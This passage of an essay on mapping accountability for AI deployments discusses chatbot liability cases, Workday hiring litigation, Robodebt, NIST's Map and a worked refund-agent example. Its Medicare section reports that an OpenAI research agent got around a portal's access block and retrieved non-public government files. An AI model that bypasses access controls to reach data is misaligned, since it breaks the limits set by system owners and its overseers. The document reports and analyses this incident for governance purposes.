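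*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, applied similar reasoning to a chatbot. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could book at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay him the difference.

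Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online forum for small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer, since nobody had told him to trust one part of the site more than another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including fees and interest.

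The decision does not bind other courts, and the sum is small. It is useful for mapping because Moffatt did not need to find out who had built the chatbot, which model it used or why it gave a wrong answer. It was enough that the deployer had made a statement to a customer on its own website. A rejected job applicant is in a weaker position, because she usually has no statement to rely on and must show that the employer broke a specific law.

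### A vendor as the employer's agent

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether she could also sue the vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and that every employer rejected him. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in federal court in California, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

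Workday replied that it sells software and that its customers do the hiring. US discrimination laws define an employer to include its agents, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent of its customers. According to Mobley, employers had handed Workday a task they traditionally perform, rejecting some candidates and advancing others. The judge distinguished this from supplying a spreadsheet, which an employer can use to filter candidates but only by the employer's own criteria. She thought treating software differently from a human recruiter could severely weaken the discrimination laws. She rejected a second theory, that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it finds workers for employers.

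In May 2025 she let the age claim go ahead as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can join if Workday's system denied them a recommendation. Both rulings decided whether the claim could continue, not whether the tools discriminate.

The distinction between applying someone else's criteria and contributing one's own fits the payroll case closely. The provider's customers do choose the cut-off and make the hiring decisions, as it says, but the provider chose the nine-point deduction that led to the applicant's rejection. Under Judge Lin's reasoning, a map showing who set each criterion would be useful evidence about whether the provider took part in the decision. The applicant would still have to connect the deduction to a legally protected characteristic, for example by showing that it counts against women more often than men.

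All these cases begin after someone has suffered a loss. Illinois's SB 315 uses independent audits, which can find a problem before anyone knows enough to sue. An auditor meets Bovens's definition of a forum only if it can question the company and a bad result has consequences. A mapper should therefore record who appoints the auditor, what it may inspect, and who must act on its report.

### Inside Medicare's statistics portal

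In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the agent, an unreleased model, to research medical spending. When the statistics portal blocked its access to some information, the agent bypassed the block and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records. A company spokesperson told Information Age that the information it reached included aggregate health statistics and internal file names (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

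Documents that the government tabled in parliament in November show how news of the breach passed from one organisation to the next. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* and are in Australian time, which is probably why other accounts put the breach on 18 June.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
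| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips at Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear about it | 92 |

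OpenAI knew about a hole in the portal for at least 29 days before the only organisation able to close it did. Anyone else who found the hole in that time could have used it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the breach might never have become known without the email.

Kwon said this on 6 October in Sydney, before a parliamentary committee on AI. He apologised and said the delay arose because OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before speaking to those affected, and because its staff had treated the matter as technical and looked for technical counterparts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear. The committee could question Kwon and embarrass OpenAI, but it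 could not fine the company.

The questioning, or at least the publicity, seems to have had some effect. Kwon said that OpenAI now gives notice even when it does not fully understand an incident, and that it had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that such notices were still voluntary, and said they would welcome a law requiring them (CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*).

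A forum with power to punish existed, but nobody used it. The Australian Federal Police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not started a criminal investigation. On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to give rapid notice or for refusing independent checks. The government will also consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from engaging in harmful conduct, and it expects to introduce the legislation in 2027.

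The government had to answer too. Documents requested by Senator Fatima Payman show that officials first rated the incident as low-impact, with no regulatory implications. Services Australia's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. A breached agency is a victim, but it also has a reason to keep the breach quiet. Both the company and the agency answer to Parliament, which is probably why the public now knows about the nine days between OpenAI's email and the call to the prime minister's office.

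Under European law, by comparison, developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the AI Office within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe, according to Fortune (2026). Counted from 12 August, a 15-day limit would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. However, reading aggregate statistics might not count as a serious incident. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act also excludes research and testing on a model before its release, except for testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers could disagree about whether that exception covers an unreleased agent with access to the live internet.

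The European Commission did receive a report from OpenAI about another incident, in which agents took over a German wiki, but would not say when it arrived. A regulator can therefore know whether a company met its deadline when the public does not. OpenAI complained in September that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour (Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*). The complaint was fair about the details, but a company can tell a website's owner about a security hole without an industry standard.

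### Extending duties to suppliers

A forum can also have the right powers, but not over the company that needs to answer. Reed and colleagues give the example of Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, which investigated AI-generated sexual images on the platform X. Ofcom could examine whether X had protected its users from encountering illegal images, but not how the AI system Grok had created them as a stand-alone service.

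They found the same pattern in data protection and financial services. Most duties fall on the organisation that uses an AI system in a regulated activity, such as a bank, while its suppliers have much of the knowledge and control. The bank may be liable for risks it can neither understand nor control.

Reed and colleagues would still keep the bank primarily responsible. The bank cannot control everything the AI does, but it chose to use the AI and runs the service in which the AI acts on its behalf. Another argument comes from data protection law. A company that lets an agent decide how to process personal data has itself made a decision about processing, so it cannot separate the agent's conduct from its own. Reed and colleagues would also give suppliers duties, based on what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, without reducing the bank's duties.

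Contracts are one way to reach the suppliers. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority already requires firms that outsource important work to get the supplier's promise that it will disclose developments that could seriously affect its work, cooperate with the regulator, and give the firm, its auditors and the regulator access to data and premises. Because every bank has to ask for these terms, technology companies have started to offer them as standard. This solves part of the logistics firm's bargaining problem, since a supplier can ignore one customer but not a whole industry. However, suppliers of AI agents may resist making promises about how an agent will perform, because the main risk is that it does something nobody predicted.

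The other way is to regulate suppliers directly. Since 2025 the UK Treasury has been able to designate a company as a *critical third party* if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A designated company must assess itself every year, rehearse its response to incidents and submit to an annual review. Reed and colleagues expected the first designations of major AI providers by the end of 2026.

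They raise several objections to their own proposal. Many suppliers are foreign, and their governments may object. If every country extended its rules to the same few developers, the rules would overlap and sometimes conflict, especially on online content, where national laws differ widely. The regulator would also have to combine reports from banks and suppliers into a picture of the whole system, and the people best able to do that probably work for the AI companies. Microsoft funded the research and is a supplier that these duties could cover. A supplier benefits from keeping the user primarily responsible but not from direct regulation, so the funding does not obviously explain the conclusions.

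Each of these duties needs a standard for judging the AI's performance. Reed and colleagues propose that the AI should do at least as well as a human in the same situation, and that other professionals could assess whether it did. The UK's law on automated vehicles already uses the standard of "careful and competent human drivers". This works reasonably well for driving or reading X-rays, where people agree on what a mistake is. It would help the payroll applicant less, because a careful and competent recruiter might also have marked her down for two years out of work.

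Designation has a narrower purpose than the contracts. It is meant to protect the financial system, and a model that unfairly refuses loans to a few hundred carers does not threaten financial stability. If someone at a bank knew to ask, the bank could use its contract to demand the scoring rules on the carers' behalf.

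## What does a map show about whether a deployment is governable?

A bank that can demand a supplier's scoring rules still has to decide whether to use the supplier's system. Each map described so far helps with part of that decision. A deployment can do well on one map and badly on another, so a deployer needs to read them together.

### Five questions about each decision

The test below is a synthesis of those methods. No single source proposes it, and nobody has validated it. The mapper first lists the consequential decisions. These are decisions that can cost someone something they will struggle to get back, and decisions that change how the system will treat later cases. The mapper then asks five questions about each one:

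- Does a named person or organisation have the *authority* to make it? A responsibility model should supply the name, unless the party lies beyond the deployer's accountability horizon.
- Does that same party have enough *understanding* of it, in the time available? This is Romanchuk and Bondar's verification capacity, and an information-flow model shows whether the necessary facts arrive.
- Can an order to *stop* or change the system arrive before the harm does? The answer comes from a control structure with a delay marked on every link.
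- Can the people affected reach a *forum* that can impose consequences?
- Did whoever bears the loss have any *control* over it? This comes from the York group's work on how one actor's choices leave another with the risk, and from Benjamin's practice of starting with the people most affected.

Howarth (2026), in *Judgment Preservation in Augmented Intelligence Systems*, gives a similar list for AI that acts on an organisation's behalf. He argues that an organisation can govern such a system only if it sets limits on what the system may do, rechecks at the moment of action whether the case still falls within them, gives overseers the competence and power to intervene, and keeps records from which it can learn. An overseer needs authority, competence, time, information and the organisation's backing all at once, which is a good reason to require authority and understanding of the same party.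 Howarth's four conditions do not cover who bears the loss, so a shop could meet all of them and still pass the loss from every mistake on to its customers.

A decision is not ungovernable just because the people it affects have no control over it. Hardly any customer controls how a shop decides refunds, for example. But a forum is essential for people without control, because they cannot prevent a loss and can only try to recover it afterwards.

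### A refund agent

Suppose an online shoe shop buys a refund agent from a vendor, which built it on another company's model. The shop receives 500 refund requests a day, for £40 on average. The agent reads the customer's message, the order and the returns page on the shop's website. It grants 400 requests and refuses 100. It also closes about five accounts a day because it judges that their owners are abusing refunds. The customer service manager oversees refunds and has two hours a day to check the agent's work.

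| Decision | Authority | Understanding | Stop or change in time | Forum | Control over the loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund granted | Yes: the manager, up to £100 | Yes: the log shows the order and the rule | Yes: she can switch the agent off | Yes: the shop's owners can question her | Yes: the shop bears the loss and sets the limit | Passes |
| Refund refused | Yes: the manager | No: she can read only 20 of the 100 | Yes: the same switch | No: appeals go back to the agent | No: the customer bears it | Fails |
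| Account closed | No: the vendor supplied the function switched on | No: the vendor keeps its abuse score secret | No: reopening takes five days | No: the complaint form requires a login | No: the customer bears it | Fails |
| Policy text changed | Yes: the head of marketing | No: he does not know that the agent reads the page | No: nobody notices for two weeks | No: appeals go back to the agent | No: the customer bears it | Fails |
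| Model updated | Yes: the developer | No: it cannot see the shop's refunds | No: no notice, and no way back | No: customers and the shop have no claim on the developer | No: customers and the shop bear it | Fails |

Granting refunds passes because the shop risks its own money and can limit the risk. If the agent started granting every request, the shop would pay out an extra £4,000 before the manager looked at the next day's total. She can answer for that loss without reading each case.

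A refusal takes about six minutes to check, because someone has to look at the customer's photos and messages, so the manager can check 20 in two hours. The other 80 customers are refused on the agent's decision alone, and if they appeal, the same agent rereads the same page. They could sue, but few people would do so over £40.

The agent's ability to close accounts fails every test, although each company can explain its own part. The vendor says the shop can turn the function off, but the shop never knew it was on. The customer loses any store credit in the account and cannot log in to complain. Howarth would call this a missing limit, because nobody at the shop specified what the agent was not allowed to do.

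The last two rows are easy to leave out because they don't concern a particular customer. Suppose the marketing department shortens "within 30 days of delivery" to "within 30 days" to fit the page on a phone. The agent then counts from the order date. Delivery takes five days, so a customer who asks for a refund 28 days after delivery is on day 33, and the agent refuses. If this happens to ten people a day for two weeks before anyone notices, 140 customers lose a total of £5,600. A mapper who examined only the refusals would see the agent applying the policy correctly.

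A model update can do the same even if nobody at the shop changes anything. The new version might treat faint creases in a photo as wear and refuse 130 requests a day instead of 100. The manager can still switch the agent off, but then her staff must handle 500 requests a day, which takes 50 hours of work. If the shop cut its staff when it bought the agent, she cannot leave it off for long.

Four of the five decisions fail, but the failures differ in severity. A wrong refusal costs £40, and the shop can reverse it with an apology. After a wrong closure, someone might also lose several years of receipts and a warranty. The mapper should report the size of the loss and the number of people affected for each failure, rather than a single score such as "one out of five".

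### What the repairs cost

Each kind of failure has a usual repair. The costs below are based on the assumptions that staff time costs £15 an hour, one in ten refused customers appeals, and an appeal takes 15 minutes.

| Failure | Repair | Cost to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has authority | Reassign it: the manager takes charge of closures, and the function stays off until she does | Some abuse continues meanwhile, and she can be blamed for wrong closures |
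| Nobody with authority understands | Limit output: the agent may refuse only the 20 requests she can read, and grants the rest | Up to £3,200 a day in extra refunds |
| A stop or change comes too late | Add contract rights: notice of model updates, and 30 more days on the old version | A higher fee, if the vendor agrees at all |
| Affected people have no forum | Fund an appeal route: a second person who can reverse the decision, and an outside arbitrator | About £38 a day, plus the arbitrator's fees |
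| Those who bear the loss had no control | Keep the decision human: staff hear from the customer before refusing a refund or closing an account | About £175 a day, and slower replies |

The £175 covers ten hours for refusals and 100 minutes for closures, at 20 minutes each. It makes limiting output look like poor value here. When the manager runs out of time, the shop still has to deal with the unread requests, and granting one costs £40 while reading one costs £1.50. The comparison would be different for a system whose safe default costs little, such as one that leaves a suspicious email in a folder.

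Keeping both decisions human and funding appeals would cost about £213 a day, before the arbitrator's fees. Without the agent, the shop would spend £750 a day on staff. If the vendor charges £200 a day, the agent saves £550 a day before these repairs and still saves about £337 after them. If a deployer leaves the repairs out of this calculation, some of the savings it counts are costs it has moved to its customers.

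Changes to the policy text take less work to handle. The agent can read a fixed copy of the returns page that only the manager can replace. Before replacing it, she can run 50 old requests through the agent to see which answers change. If she repeats this test every morning, she will also catch many model updates. This arrangement takes less time than an appeal, but marketing may have to wait a day for new wording to take effect.

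As with the guidewords, the mapper has to repeat the five questions after each repair. If the shop makes the manager responsible for closures but gives her no access to the vendor's abuse score, it has moved the failure from authority to understanding. Human decision-making can also weaken over time through what Howarth calls *authority creep*, in which staff defer to advice so routinely that it becomes a rule. He also warns that a route for raising doubts stops working if managers treat using it as inefficient, so the shop should not rank staff by how quickly they agree with the agent.

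His most practical suggestion is an *authorisation register*, a plain-language record of what each system may do and in which cases, what it may not do, and when a person must take over. For the refund agent, a few lines would be enough: it may grant refunds up to £100 and draft refusals for staff, but it may not close accounts. While trying to write the rule about accounts, the shop would have discovered that the agent was able to close them.

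### When not to deploy

When a row fails, the first response should be to take that decision away from the system. The shop can let the agent grant refunds while staff decide refusals and closures. If the vendor will not let the shop switch off closures by the agent, the shop should do without the agent.

A deployer should not go ahead if, after every repair it can obtain, a consequential decision still fails on authority, understanding, stopping or access to a forum. It also should not go ahead if the repairs cost more than the system saves, because it will be tempted to drop them later. The rule should be stricter when harm is irreversible. A good forum does not make up for a stop order that arrives too late, because an appeal can return £40 but cannot restore a patient's health.

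Sometimes the mapper cannot complete a row, perhaps because the vendor will not say whose model it uses. *Map*, one part of the AI risk guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that an organisation may consider a "no-go" decision if mapping the risks is prohibitively difficult. That seems better than leaving the cell blank and carrying on. *Map* also advises narrowing the task, because a chatbot that follows a fixed path with prepared answers is much easier to map than one that can discuss anything. If an agent can only grant refunds, the mapper has one row to check instead of five, or three if the mapper also includes policy changes and model updates.

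The shop's old refund desk might have failed too. An overworked clerk may have refused refunds without reading the messages, and customers may have had nobody to appeal to. A deployer should therefore fill in the same table for the existing process. If the agent makes no row worse and improves two, refusing to deploy it would protect nobody. But the deployer can't use this comparison to excuse a new failure that reaches many more people, like the one in Australia.

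### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare. It used automated averaging, not machine learning. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, described fixed business rules that stayed in place until a person changed them. The scheme is still a useful test case because its failures concerned who had authority, who could stop it and who had to answer for it, none of which depends on how sophisticated the software is.

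The Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the full overview of the Commission's report, which explains the scheme's method. The Department of Human Services compared the income people had declared with what their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed, it told the person to explain the difference online. If the person did not reply, or simply confirmed the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year, and treated the average as the person's income in each fortnight.

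Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income while she claims. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year, which the system averages to A$500 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 (an invented rule), the system calculates that she was overpaid A$175 in each of the 13 fortnights. It bills her A$2,275 plus a 10% penalty, about A$2,500 in total, although she owes nothing. An expert report for the Commission, summarised by its author in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, points out that students were particularly exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

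Employees of the Department of Human Services devised the scheme. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, agreed that the department should develop it. The document he signed noted that the scheme would need a change in the law. The proposal that reached Cabinet soon afterwards said no legislation was necessary and did not mention averaging. Cabinet approved it as part of a package the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

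Many people warned that averaging was unlawful or unfair:

| Date | Who gave the warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers and policy staff at the Department of Social Services | The proposal to Cabinet left out averaging |
| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations | Ministers defended the scheme in the media |
| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, a law firm, in draft advice | Nobody had the advice finalised or acted on it |
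| March 2019 | The government's own solicitors, about one recipient's court case | The department recalculated her debt as nil, hoping to end the case |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General | The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

Ministers could have stopped the scheme at any point. The Commission thought they should have abandoned or drastically changed it at the start of 2017, when the harm was plain from news reports, but they took another 34 months. The delay had no technical cause, since somebody only had to change a rule. An estimate of how fast an order travels, like the hospital's 42 hours, would not have shown this delay, because for most of that time nobody had given the order.

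The test separates adopting the averaging rule from raising a debt under it:

| Question | Adopting the rule | Raising a debt against one person |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Cabinet approved the scheme, but the law required actual fortnightly income | The department had no legal basis for a debt that rested only on an average |
| Understanding | The designers understood the rule; Cabinet's papers did not mention it | The department did not investigate before demanding an explanation |
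| Stop or change in time | Possible from the start; it took until November 2019 | Only if the recipient could disprove the debt |
| Forum | The Federal Court, once recipients sued | A tribunal, which cancelled individual debts |
| Control over the loss | None for recipients | Little, without old payslips |

Both decisions fail. Anyone can understand the averaging rule after one example, so better explanations of the software would not have helped the officials who designed it. Staff could not properly check individual debts because there were too many. They used to review about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to contain a large overpayment. From September 2016 the system sent 20,000 letters a week. By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online process.

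Recipients had some control in theory, since they could upload payslips. But the department asked about income from up to five years earlier, its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had closed. The designers had also left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters to make people respond online.

When a map names a forum, the mapper should also ask whether its rulings can change the rule as well as the case, and who at the deployer has to read them. Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and several of its members cancelled debts because an average does not prove what anyone earned. The department corrected those cases but went on averaging everyone else's income. It could ignore the reasoning more easily because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. If the shoe shop's appeals clerk overturns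 eight refusals in a week for the same mistake about delivery dates, she should be able to get the policy corrected.

Recipients and taxpayers bore the losses. The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that the inquiry connected the scheme to at least three suicides. According to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023), the scheme cost the government about A$565 million instead of saving money. iTnews reported that in September 2025 the government offered victims another A$475 million in compensation, subject to court approval.

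### The advantage of hindsight

It is fairer to test Robodebt on what a mapper could have found before the system went into full use in September 2016, because anyone who writes a test after reading the Commission's report can make the scheme fail it. The 2014 legal advice had already cast doubt on the authority for averaging. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could expect to average the income of most of the rest. The advice about keeping payslips was on the department's website. These facts are enough to fail the scheme on authority and on control over the loss, although nobody could yet have known how ministers would react to complaints.

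But a mapper needs honest answers. Someone who completed the table from the Cabinet proposal would have written "no change in the law needed" under authority. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Monthly update March 2026* (2026) reports that its investigation into six people referred by the Royal Commission found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and four had not. The update names the two as Mark Withnell, who intentionally misled Department of Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015, and Serena Wilson, who intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

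The second finding matters for anyone who relies on outside review. The Ombudsman investigated the scheme and reported in April 2017 that its rules reflected the law, and ministers then cited that report against critics. A map made at that point would have shown a working forum that had recently found in the scheme's favour. Mappers should record what evidence a forum saw and who supplied it, and ask for the original legal advice instead of a summary, though these checks can still fail if people are prepared to lie.

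Answerability for Robodebt came very late, with a finding eleven years after the deception over the Cabinet submission. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that the anti-corruption body decided to investigate only after a former High Court judge, appointed in December 2024, had reconsidered the referrals. The body heard the six people and 33 other witnesses in private.

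The 57 recommendations in the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) include repairs for most of the failures in the table:

- Any legal advice on whether a proposal needs a change in the law should go to Cabinet ministers with the proposal.
- Frontline staff should have a way to report problems, and managers a process for responding.
- Agencies should finalise draft legal advice within three months or document why they have not.
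- People affected by automated decisions should have a clear route to review, and departments should make the business rules available to independent experts.
- Senior officials should hear about tribunal decisions that raise significant legal questions, and the tribunal should publish them.
- Department heads should have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations.

The Commission also asked the government to consider a body that could monitor and audit automated decisions. UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* reports that the government accepted this, along with a legal framework for automation. The Royal Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, was cautious about how much her recommendations could achieve, writing that preventing another Robodebt would depend on the will of the government of the day. The usefulness of any map, including this one, likewise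 depends on whether those with the power to act on it are willing to do so.

### NIST's Map and published responsibility maps

NIST's guidance is the closest existing instrument. Its Map function tells organisations what to establish about an AI system before they decide whether to use it, and offers suggested actions and questions to document. Many of them overlap with the five questions:

| Question | Closest prompt in NIST's Map | Difference |
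|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who is responsible for the AI's decisions, and how has the organisation delegated authority? | Very little |
| Understanding | Do staff have the skills, training and resources for their role? | It asks about staff in general more than about a particular decision |
| Stop or change in time | At what level of risk should the organisation withdraw the system? | It sets a threshold for stopping, but no time limit |
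| Forum | How far can affected people test the system and give feedback? | Nobody has to answer feedback |
| Control over the loss | Who could be harmed, and how? | It identifies the people at risk, but not what they could do about it |

NIST covers much that the five questions leave out, such as the quality of the training data, whether a tool without AI would do the job, and how the system depends on other AI systems. It also says deployment decisions should be independent of anyone's financial or reputational interests. Robodebt would have done badly on that point, because its designers were trying to deliver savings ministers wanted. NIST is revising the framework, so the prompts may change.

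The full NIST list is probably too long for the shoe shop. NIST suggests consulting affected communities and bringing in experts from several disciplines, which suits a government department better than a firm with two people handling refunds. The shop could start with the five questions and use NIST's list for the decisions that fail them. A department planning a system like Robodebt should use both the questions and the full list.

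Two works from 2026 suggest making similar information a condition of building or certifying certain systems. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report, considers AI systems that could qualify as digital public goods, a label for open software, data and standards that serve development goals and meet certain safeguards. It recommends requiring responsibility maps and ways to obtain redress across the whole value chain. Requiring both is sensible because a map can help people work out whom to ask for redress, but they also need a way to obtain it.

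Certification could help enforce the requirement, because the certifying body could refuse a system without a map. No AI system has yet received the label, so nobody knows how such a map would work in practice. The developer of an open model may also have no control over a copy that a health ministry runs itself. In that case, the map would have to show that the power to stop the system had passed to the ministry.

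*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) is about machines that form hypotheses, carry out experiments and revise their beliefs. King built an early example, Adam, which investigated yeast genes with laboratory robots. He warns that such systems could automate error and connect reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions, and calls for complete provenance, accountability, safety and governance. Provenance helps people understand an experiment afterwards, but a laboratory would also need to know who may halt a robot mid-experiment, and how quickly.

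That map can follow King's distinctions between types of system. An AI assistant analyses data under a scientist's direction, a self-driving laboratory chooses and runs experiments within a set field, and an AI Scientist also forms the hypotheses. The laboratory should add a row for each step that passes from a person to the machine. Letting the machine choose which compound to test next may be harmless in a search for better battery materials, but it needs much closer attention if the robot can handle toxins.

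### Do maps change decisions?

There is very little evidence that maps make deployments easier to govern. Howarth offers a conceptual model but doesn't test it empirically, and NIST's Map gives no results from organisations that followed it. The best example remains the Swedish municipality, which changed how it recorded hiring decisions after researchers mapped the process. But this is a single case, the municipality had asked for the assessment, and nobody knows whether it would have made the change without the diagrams.

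Robodebt gives reason to doubt that a map would change a decision on its own. In 2014 the government's own lawyers advised the department proposing the scheme, in writing, that averaging did not fit the law, which was the most important fact about the scheme. A table with "no authority" in the first cell would have contained the same information. But the officials who received the advice had savings to deliver, and it never reached Cabinet. A map seems most likely to change a decision if it goes to someone who can refuse the deployment and does not depend on it going ahead.

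Deployers could collect better evidence with little extra work. Before mapping a system, a deployer would write down what it intended to let the system do, on what date and with how many staff, and later compare that plan with what it actually did. If 50 organisations tried this and 48 went ahead exactly as planned, mapping probably had little effect on their decisions. If many of them withdrew a decision from the system, as the shoe shop should with account closures, researchers could then check whether fewer customers lost money as a result.
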